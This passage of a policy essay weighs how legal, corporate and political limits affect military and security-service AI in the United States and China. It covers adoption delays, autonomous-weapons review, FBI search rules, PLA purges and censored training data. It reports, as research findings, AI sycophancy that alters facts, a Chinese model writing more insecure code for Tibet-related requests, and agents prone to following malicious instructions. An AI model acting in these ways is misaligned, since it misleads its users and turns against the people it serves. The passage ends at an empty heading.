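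Substitution could also fail if one company got far ahead, and Mythos was a mild example. If a future model were two years ahead of its rivals instead of seven months, its maker's refusals would matter a great deal to an army, and the objection's second premise, that no substitute exists, would hold. Whether the limit was a handicap would still depend on what it covered. An army might lose a war if the leading company refused all targeting work, but it would be little weaker against China if the company refused only to let its model profile Americans.

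But these are also the conditions in which a developer limit would protect anybody. As long as the government can switch to another supplier within weeks, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance stops it from using Claude for that purpose but doesn't stop the surveillance. Because switching is so easy, the limit barely weakens American power, but it is also a weak defence against an American president. A statute would protect people better because the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers, though a badly drafted one could also do real military damage.

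## What limits cost democratic armies and security services in practice

Anthropic's two prohibitions removed little that the Pentagon was using, but most limits on armies and security services come from governments' own rules. If those rules were a serious handicap, officials would probably mention them when explaining why their forces have been slow to adopt AI. Auditors, a parliamentary committee and the Pentagon's leaders have all published explanations since the start of 2025, in which they mostly blame other things.

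### Why adoption is slow

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining how they buy AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), draws on interviews with officials at five agencies, including the Pentagon, and a close study of 13 purchases. The auditors kept the difficulties that most of the agencies mentioned, sorted the most common into six groups, and confirmed that all five agencies had faced all six. These are a shortage of technical experts, uncertain rights to data and software, slow contracting, vague requirements, difficult testing, and unpredictable prices. GAO did not rank the six, and none of them is a legal or ethical rule about what AI may do.

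Some of these obstacles are very large. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding an ordinary contract can take two years. The Army turned down one offer of targeting software for a new infantry vehicle because the licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 lists data sharing, security approvals for software, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring as "blockers". It does not rank them or give evidence for any of them. It does not mention the directive on autonomous weapons, and the limits on use that it attacks are those in companies' usage policies. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of a speech Hegseth gave that month, adds a complaint that useful data is "stranded" in separate databases,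 some of it behind legal barriers.

Security approval causes the longest delay that anyone has quantified. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the risk that hackers could exploit it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. An AI model is badly out of date by then. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, calls the process a major barrier between America's best technology and its troops. The approval is meant to keep intruders out and does not stop a president from misusing AI. The Pentagon does need some check of this kind. MeriTalk reported that the department's inspector general found required security controls missing on Advana, a data platform that draws on 437 other systems.

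Studies outside the Pentagon reached similar conclusions. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, used federal jobs data, White House memoranda and interviews with technologists at eight agencies. It blamed a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, problems with procurement and funding, and low public trust in AI, according to a summary in Fortune (2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee asked for better digital infrastructure, skills and data management, simpler procurement and security rules, and more willingness to "fail fast", according to City AM's *MOD urged to learn from Ukraine’s war with Russia and ’embrace AI’*.

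| Cause of delay | GAO | Pentagon memorandum | Brookings | UK committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills and hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | | |
| Networks and security approval | | Yes | | Yes |
| Risk-averse culture | | | Yes | Yes |
| Legal or ethical limits on use | | Companies' policies only | | Not examined |

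More sources name procurement and skills than any other cause, but this count is a poor guide to how much delay each cause creates. Brookings looked at the whole government, not just the armed forces. The British committee's report to the UK Parliament explains that it left out ethics because a House of Lords committee had already covered autonomous weapons. People who buy software are also a poor source on the effects of a ban on spying, since nobody negotiates a contract for something the law forbids. A "risk-averse culture" may partly result from rules, as it did among the FBI agents who held back more than the law required before 2001.

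A better test is to remove the rules and see whether adoption speeds up. The Pentagon has partly done this through its Barrier Removal Board. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the removal of barriers over the past 18 months is welcome, but that the department now lacks the staff, the infrastructure and the ability to evaluate what it deploys. Without these, it says, AI is likely to stay confined to a few keen offices. This is one article's judgment, though it fits what the auditors heard. Bad management has also caused some delay. In 2024 an evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was late with its own adoption plan and AI policy.

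Civilian AI laws could add some indirect delay. Most exempt the armed forces, but the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns that they may still affect which products companies develop, and so what armies can buy.

### What each check costs

There is no public case of the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons refusing or delaying a weapon. The Pentagon created the review in 2012, and in 2019 a spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Pentagon officials declined to discuss specific systems when DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether they had approved any autonomous weapons. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must now report to it every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the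 Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The review could still deter engineers from designing some weapons, an effect that wouldn't show up in refusals. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the review as "incredibly rigorous", and an engineer may design a weapon that doesn't need it to avoid the paperwork. But American weapons are late for many other reasons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes meant to deliver within five years had started with technology that needed longer to develop.

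The United States does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. CSIS points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A commander has to judge that an attack is lawful, but that judgment can cover the launch of a missile that later finds a radar by itself.

If the Pentagon did require a person to approve each planned strike, it would mainly need more staff. Suppose an air campaign hits 1,000 targets a day and an officer spends ten minutes checking each one. That takes about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, which any large military can provide. The checks need not delay the campaign, because many officers can work at once and a strike on a building can usually wait an hour. It is harder to fit in a check when the target is about to move, as a mobile missile launcher might be.

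The pace in this example is realistic. Army instructors teach that one cell coordinating artillery and air support can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while American forces in the 2026 war with Iran were hitting more than 1,000, Stanley said in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. The comparison makes AI look more effective than it is, because it sets one cell against a whole campaign. American commanders said during the war that humans still made the final decisions about what to hit. If so, human approval did not stop them from working very fast.

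Military lawyers have a reputation for slowing operations down. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The best-known example of a lawyer causing delay is from October 2001, when an American drone over Afghanistan found a convoy thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that the commanding general held fire because his lawyer objected. Later accounts put more of the blame on confusion among the CIA, the Air Force and the general's headquarters about who was in charge. Even if Hersh was right, one lost target doesn't show how much time legal review usually takes.

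Buying from several suppliers takes money and effort up front, because each extra model has to pass its own security approval and testing. But relying on one supplier is risky too. Early in 2026 Claude was the only AI model on a number of the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), and this gave Anthropic some leverage. Hegseth's memorandum orders programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts and calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. A department that could do both would be able to add a second supplier at little expense. In the Anthropic dispute, the main expense seemed to be replacing everything users had built on the old model.

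The clearest measured effect of a limit has been on searches of data about citizens. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and the FBI can search them by an American's name or phone number. It made about three million such searches in 2021, by official count. The bureau then changed its system so that agents had to opt in to searching this data, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2023 it made about 57,000 searches. That is a drop of about 95 percent even after excluding some 1.9 million searches in 2021 that came from one investigation of foreign hackers.

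FBI leaders praised these rules and cited them as a reason Congress need not go further. This suggests that most of the lost searches were worth very little, though we can't tell from the count whether any would have been useful.

A warrant would be a much heavier requirement. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, argued that it would amount to a ban, because agents often search before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge, and a court application may take too long when a threat is moving fast. A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board nevertheless recommended in 2023 that a court approve searches for information about Americans. The House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 on a vote of 212 to 212. Wray's point about timing is reasonable, and the House proposal partly addressed it with exceptions for emergencies and for some searches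 aimed at cyberattacks.

Because searches of the same database were logged, auditors could discover how FBI agents had misused it. They found a batch of searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and others on people arrested during the 2020 protests after the murder of George Floyd. Keeping such records costs little, so the main expense is paying people to read them. That expense may fall as AI gets better at spotting suspicious searches. Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a complete log of a security service's searches would be valuable to a foreign spy who stole it.

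### When a human is too slow

A ten-minute check is too slow to help against a missile that arrives in one minute. A ship's radar may not detect an anti-ship missile flying just above the waves until it is 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, that leaves the crew about 80 seconds to respond. If twenty missiles arrive together, no crew can consider each one in that time.

Requiring a human to approve every shot would be a severe handicap in missile defence, but the United States has no such rule. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the autonomous weapons directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to that mode.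 The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

Cheap attack drones make the same problem more common, since a swarm can threaten a fuel depot as easily as a warship. The purchasing process seems to have held back American defences against them. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

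Cyber defence works faster than people can follow, and the directive also leaves it unrestricted because it excludes cyber weapons. Ordinary companies routinely use software that cuts off an infected computer without asking anyone. An automated counterattack on another country's network would be different, because it could start a conflict before any minister could be consulted. It could also hit the wrong target, since attackers often work through other people's computers.

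Ukraine provides the best evidence that human control can be a handicap when attacking. Drones account for an estimated 70 to 80 percent of casualties there, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Pilots steer most of these drones by video over a radio link, which both sides jam. Some pilots have responded by using kilometres of fibre-optic cable instead, but the cable can snag or break. The other solution, Horowitz explained, is "last-mile autonomy", in which the drone continues to its target by itself when the signal drops.

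Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without autonomous guidance and fewer than two with it. The figures are rough and depend on how well the system works despite smoke, trees and decoys. But even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army short of both drones and pilots.

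A rule that a human must keep control until the moment of impact would eliminate most of this benefit. American policy has no such rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The category includes some guided missiles that home in on a target after launch. A drone that locks on to the tank its pilot chose would fit that description. If the drone instead flew into an area and picked out any tank it recognized, it would be an autonomous weapon, and the senior review would apply.

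That review happens when developers design and field a weapon, so it doesn't slow down soldiers in combat, but it could slow down the people who update the weapon. The text published by the Department of Defense requires a fresh review of an approved weapon before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. In Ukraine, jamming methods change within weeks, so collecting six signatures from senior officials for every major update would be far too slow. In a war, officials would probably waive the review, because the rule allows a waiver for urgent military need. The case for a waiver is weaker in peacetime, when an army should be practising fast updates. Congress or the Pentagon could reduce the delay by approving a range of updates in advance and keeping the full review for new kinds of target.

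### Checks that make weapons work better

Armies have practical reasons to want checks on their weapons. Horowitz said that nobody wants weapons to work more than the people whose lives depend on them. In March 2026 he also thought that large language models were not ready to guide autonomous weapons and would probably not pass the Pentagon's review. If he was right, the review would have blocked only a weapon that was not fit to use.

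The American Patriot missile system shows what can go wrong when people trust automation too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and apparently destroyed them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after his aircraft warned him that it was hostile. He destroyed part of the battery, but nobody was hurt.

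A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The system for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed badly, which was unsurprising because the same fault had appeared in many training exercises.

Mistakes were likely because there were about 41,000 allied sorties during the main fighting and only nine ballistic missiles. If a system wrongly classifies just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat, it will misidentify about four friendly aircraft in such a war. An army that controls the sky therefore has a lot to lose from a weapon that fires even slightly too readily.

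But human approval alone did not save the Tornado. The Patriot had misidentified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry blamed causes including overly broad criteria for identifying such missiles, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal, and training that had not taught the crew to recognize false alarms. Better testing and training would have helped more than an extra approval step. An army has to do both before a war, and some of that work takes a long time.

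Weapons testing could be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's methods with those of leading companies, which test repeatedly, in short rounds, while developing a product. It concluded that adopting the companies' methods could get weapons to troops sooner. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut staff at its independent testing office. The office has since missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected its work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

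The evidence from Gaza is much less certain, because it comes mainly from anonymous sources. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes two Israeli AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, as tools for high-precision targeting. The Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* gave a very different account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The outlets reported that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also reported that, after the army checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90 percent correct, officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

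If the reported figures are right and the error rate held for everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Some had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that had once belonged to one, and twenty seconds is too short to discover that. An army that approves strikes this way can truthfully say that a human approved every one, but it gains almost nothing from that approval. The reports are better evidence that a token check fails than that a thorough one works, because they don't show how many mistakes a slower check would have caught.

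The public evidence from the Iran war is mostly about pace. Stanley's figure of more than 1,000 targets a day shows how much AI-assisted forces can do, but not how many of the targets were correct. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated information that listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. The reports did not establish that AI had chosen the target. Outdated information is a common source of error, and someone with a recent satellite photograph might have caught it in ten minutes, but an army striking 1,000 targets a day needs enough people to make those checks.

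Horowitz worries more about how generals use AI software than about drones. Soldiers train with their weapons and follow set procedures, but a senior commander may have little experience with the software that now summarizes the battlefield and recommends what to do. People tend to trust such systems more than their reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. A mistake at that level could do far more damage than one faulty drone, and the directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover this software.

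### Limits by measured cost

The figures below measure different things, so the table groups them by how much anyone knows, with the limits that have a number first.

| Limit | Measured cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of attack drones until impact | Under jamming, hit rates of perhaps 10–20% instead of 70–80% | Bondar's estimate from Ukraine; American policy has no such rule |
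| Security approval of software | Up to two years | Statement by the Pentagon's AI chief |
| Buying from several suppliers | Four days to install one new model; up to six months allowed to phase out an old one | Events of the Anthropic dispute |
| FBI's internal rules on searching Americans' messages | About 95% fewer searches; effect on investigations unknown | Official counts, 2021 and 2023 |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | No public measurement, and no known refusal or delay | Pentagon statements |
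| Human approval of planned strikes | No measured delay; about 21 officers for 1,000 targets a day | Arithmetic, assuming ten minutes per target |
| Human approval of each shot in missile defence | No measurement, but probably disastrous | Flight times; American policy has no such rule |
| Legal review of strikes | Not established; one disputed missed target in 2001 | Press reports |
| Warrants for searching Americans' messages | Not established; the FBI predicted something close to a ban | Argument by the FBI's director |
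| Logging and audit | Not established | |

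## What constrains AI in autocracies

Limits on military AI handicap a democracy less if its rivals are also constrained. The objection's third premise, that China and Russia accept no equivalent limits, is close to true of legal limits. But a ruler whom no court can stop still has to worry about generals who might overthrow him and officials who hide bad news, and both worries affect what his army can do with AI.

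### China's rules and who can enforce them

Chinese diplomats support human control of weapons. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Legal analysts read the proposal as banning only weapons with all five features, which hardly any army would want. Under that reading, a drone that finds and attacks people by itself would be allowed if its operators could stop it.

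China did not sign the American-led declaration on responsible military AI, though it endorsed a looser call to action at a 2023 conference in The Hague, as Araya and He point out in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (2024). Neither document gives anyone the power to overrule the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Communist Party.

China's rules for civilian AI are much stricter. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, describes a central registry of public AI products and a security assessment that developers must pass before release. Models must "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce text that "subverts state power". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Developers must also reject any source of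 training text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful.

These rules protect the party by restricting what AI can tell the public, but they give people no protection from the party's own use of AI. They cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that the army builds for itself.

Chinese citizens can enforce some limits against companies. In 2020 a law professor, Guo Bing, won a case against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had required him to scan his face. But Chinese courts answer to the party, and no one has won a comparable case against the police over city-wide surveillance. The legislature is no more independent. It can formally dismiss members of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, but Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reports that it removed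 the two generals only in August, seven months after the defence ministry had announced that they were under investigation.

Chinese companies can't enforce a limit either. A 2017 law obliges all organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and Remler writes that companies lack the legal grounds and political freedom to refuse the party. A Chinese company could not bring a lawsuit like Anthropic's. Remler acknowledges that practical friction slows the army's adoption of civilian technology, and some of that friction may be reluctance. But citizens can't rely on secret delays by companies for protection.

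### Armies that frighten their rulers

An army strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy is usually strong enough to overthrow its own government. Rulers guard against this through coup-proofing, often by making their armed forces less effective.

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how a ruler's fear of coups can weaken his army. Such a ruler promotes loyal officers over able ones. He restricts large exercises, since brigades that can manoeuvre together can also march on the capital. He makes commanders ask permission for small decisions and has them spy on each other instead of sharing what they know. All four practices hurt an army in a modern war, where units have to coordinate quickly and react to surprises.

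Talmadge's most striking case is Iraq, because Saddam Hussein tried both approaches. He tightly controlled his officers for much of the war with Iran, and his army did badly despite being much better equipped. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, he let part of the army train hard, promoted more officers on merit and gave them more freedom to decide. In April 1988 these forces retook al-Faw in under two days. Better command doesn't fully explain the victory, since Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons. Talmadge also compared the two Vietnams. Both were autocracies, but the North's leaders had less to fear from their officers and built a far better army. This evidence suggests that a ruler's fear of his army weakens it. Four countries are a small sample, but Biddle and Long's finding about coups and battlefield losses is consistent with that conclusion.

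China has some of these habits. PLA units have a political commissar, a party official who shares command with the military officer. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws partly on interviews with foreign officers who have dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. It predicts that dual command will cause disagreement in combat and limit initiative, and that the PLA will struggle with targets nobody planned for. AI could speed up work on such targets only if someone has the authority to act on the result.

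### The purges

Xi has removed generals on a scale unprecedented in the PLA's history. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a set of expert essays using a new database, counts 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. In one essay, Taylor Fravel of MIT calculates that the purges have hit about 52 percent of the PLA's roughly 176 leading positions.

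The formal punishments took most of the year. In September the party's leaders expelled both men from the party and the army, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In October the Central Committee, the party's ruling assembly, removed 34 of its own members and alternates, including 16 military figures, according to 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026). The same meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). He is the only general left on the Central Military Commission, and he built his career on investigating other officers.

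Bonny Lin, another contributor to the CSIS collection, looked for effects on military exercises. In 2024, the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan three to four days after Taiwanese actions that Beijing disliked. In 2025, the April exercise began after 19 days and the December exercise after 12. The command responsible for Taiwan had no commander for nine months of that year. Lin acknowledges that Beijing may have delayed for political reasons, and four exercises are too few to determine the cause. The December exercise, held a week after a new commander took over, was also larger and better planned than the April one.

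Rebuilding will take time, because an officer usually serves three to five years in one grade before promotion. Fravel estimates that the purges have cut the pool of candidates for the top regional and service commands by more than a third. CNA reported in *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August 2026, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to fill many senior posts. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University warns American readers not to take comfort from this, because he thinks the replacements may be better educated and more technically able than the officers they replace, and Xi may trust them more.

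Experts disagree about how much of this is coup-proofing. The official charge is corruption, which Thomas Christensen of Columbia University calls a red herring, since the whole PLA has long been corrupt. He gives more weight to the accusation that Zhang Youxia disrespected Xi's authority over the army. Fravel thinks Xi was also unhappy with the army's performance. Whatever the motive, the survivors have learned that bringing Xi bad news is risky. Christensen fears that they will tell him only what he wants to hear, which could make him too confident in a crisis.

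### Trusting officers or machines

The PLA's own writings are mixed on whether machines will take over decisions from the officers Xi distrusts. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published in the official *PLA Daily* between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles insisting that a human commander has final authority over AI rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI rose 2.6-fold. Lim counted keywords, and the newspaper publishes only what officials approve, so the figures show the army's declared position and not what officers privately believe.

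Some of the worries are technical. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of 59 Chinese journal articles for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found similar doubts. Chinese specialists complained of poor data, inadequate testing, and systems whose reasoning nobody could explain, and American generals could make most of the same complaints.

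Other Chinese officers want to go faster. The major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University argued in a leading military journal that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. Xi called in July for wider military use of autonomous systems and AI.

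Distrust could slow the adoption of military AI in autocracies. A ruler who won't let a colonel move a brigade without permission has little reason to let software do it, especially software his own engineers can't fully explain. In China's military, commanders share authority with political commissars, so a second person may want to approve what the machine recommends. On this reading, China already has something like a requirement for human control, though its purpose is to protect the party rather than civilians.

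But distrust could just as well make machines attractive. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the PLA's best formations, refused to lead it into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters and went to prison for it. Other senior commanders also resisted. John Culver, a Brookings Institution fellow writing in the CSIS collection, thinks Xi's purges are partly meant to ensure that the army wouldn't hesitate if such protests happened again. Armed robots would provide that assurance more easily. Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's lack of faith in his army.

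Both readings may be right at different levels of the army. Xi could automate the work of junior and middle-ranking officers, such as finding targets and steering drones, while reserving the decision to fight for very few people. AI would make central control easier, since one headquarters could direct more units with fewer officers in between. But in war the enemy will jam the links to headquarters, and units that are cut off would need either trusted officers or autonomous weapons. A ruler with few trusted officers may well choose autonomous weapons.

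### Censored data and bad news

Autocrats interfere with the data that AI learns from. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts measured one effect of this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained the same kind of language software on two sources: Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to censorship, and Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software placed words close together if they often appeared in similar contexts. The version trained on Wikipedia placed "democracy" closer to words such as "stability", while the version trained on Baidu Baike placed it closer to "chaos". When Yang and Roberts used the two versions to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, the judgments reflected the same political slant.

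Censors remove text, and people also censor themselves. Software that predicts unrest from social media can learn little from citizens who are afraid to complain. Yang argued in later work that repression weakens the AI that a regime uses for repression, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't fix this. He also found that an autocracy could make up some of the loss with text from freer societies.

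*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, extends the argument to rulers. A democratic government learns from elections, a free press and open argument when its policies are failing. An autocrat has fewer such sources of correction. If he relies on AI trained on data that his own policies have shaped, the results may confirm what he already believes. Suppose a model classifies a province as loyal because nobody there protests, when in fact the police arrest anyone who tries. The ruler sees no reason to change course, the next year's data look the same, and discontent keeps growing. The essay proposes a mechanism but does not measure its effect, and nobody has yet shown that an AI system misled a dictator into a war.

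Newer studies have measured what political controls do to Chinese models themselves:

- Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent.
- CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write software in 2025. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the programs normally, and in 27 percent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. R1 refused 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a banned religious movement.

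The CrowdStrike result is more worrying for an army because the problem affected ordinary engineering as well as politics. The company suspected that this was an unintended side effect of political training but couldn't prove it. Remler's report also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That probably reflects weak security training rather than political censorship.

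Refusals are easier to remove than missing knowledge is to restore. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China, and reported that it reasoned as well as before. The PLA could do the same for its analysts. A model can find ships in satellite photographs without knowing about Tiananmen, but one that estimates how long the Taiwanese would resist an invasion could be badly wrong if it was trained on text that describes them as longing for unification.

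### Evidence that control helps Chinese AI

The best statistical evidence suggests that repression and innovation can strengthen each other. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which Chinese police bought in bulk during the 2010s. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese firms.

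It was hard to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy more of it where they have had trouble, so the most restless places might also have the most cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police purchases can't affect. When protests break out elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether one also happens in a particular prefecture (a district the size of a large city and its surroundings). If facial recognition works, conditions that favour protest should lead to fewer protests where the police already own more of the technology.

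| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do police buy more facial recognition after unrest? | One standard deviation more unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter |
| Does it reduce later unrest? | One standard deviation more of it cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter |
| Do the contracts help the firms? | Firms produced about 10 more software products within two years, a rise of 48.6 percent |

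(A standard deviation is a measure of how much a quantity typically varies from place to place and from quarter to quarter.)

Several checks support the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no such effect on unrest, so well-run local government is an unlikely explanation. Cameras alone had no effect, but facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half. Police forces also hired fewer people after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a modest version of the change Forethought worries about, in which software does the work of people who might have refused an order.

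The firms made more commercial software as well as more software for the police, and firms with these contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think government data helped, because a company that trains its software on police records can use what it learns elsewhere. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

The finding about unrest is statistically weaker than the one about purchases, and in some versions it barely passes a lenient test of significance. The researchers also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. Most of the new products were small improvements. The study does not directly cover armies, though a stronger AI industry is useful to any army that can draw on it.

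These results contradict the work on censored data less than they seem to. Facial recognition needs photographs and an identity register, and people can't easily hide their faces. Their opinions are harder for software to infer because they can keep those to themselves. An autocracy may therefore be very good at finding a known dissident in a crowd but poor at judging how many people in the crowd agree with him.

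### What the Chinese army buys

Purchasing records show that the PLA is buying AI widely despite its doubts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET researchers examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and military universities were prominent, but most repeat winners were newer firms or civilian universities outside the traditional defence industry. The notices exclude secret purchases, and a contract doesn't prove that the product works or that troops use it. Corruption makes both more doubtful in China than elsewhere. Jones and colleagues list defective equipment, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among corruption's likely consequences.

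Much of the software is free. China's leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The licence for DeepSeek's early models prohibited military use, but the company released R1 under a standard licence with no such condition. The earlier ban probably never stopped the PLA. In 2024 Chinese researchers with military ties described a battlefield intelligence tool built on Meta's Llama, an American open model whose terms also prohibited military use.

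Developers' limits on use can't restrain the Chinese army or the Pentagon once a good model is available for download. The further open models lag behind the best closed ones, the more capability an army gives up by relying on them.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Remler reports that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Those two American models had come out only two or three months earlier. Coding tests make some models look better than they are, and comparisons of public models leave out those that American companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Still, China's best models are close enough to America's that political controls can't have crippled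 the companies that make them.

A shortage of advanced chips explains the remaining gap better than censorship does. Chinese developers have far fewer of these chips, largely because of American export controls, and the Ukrainian-language report on PLA thinking mentions at least seven university laboratories with military links that tried to get Nvidia's. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. This can keep them close behind, but they will find it hard to get ahead that way.

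### Russia

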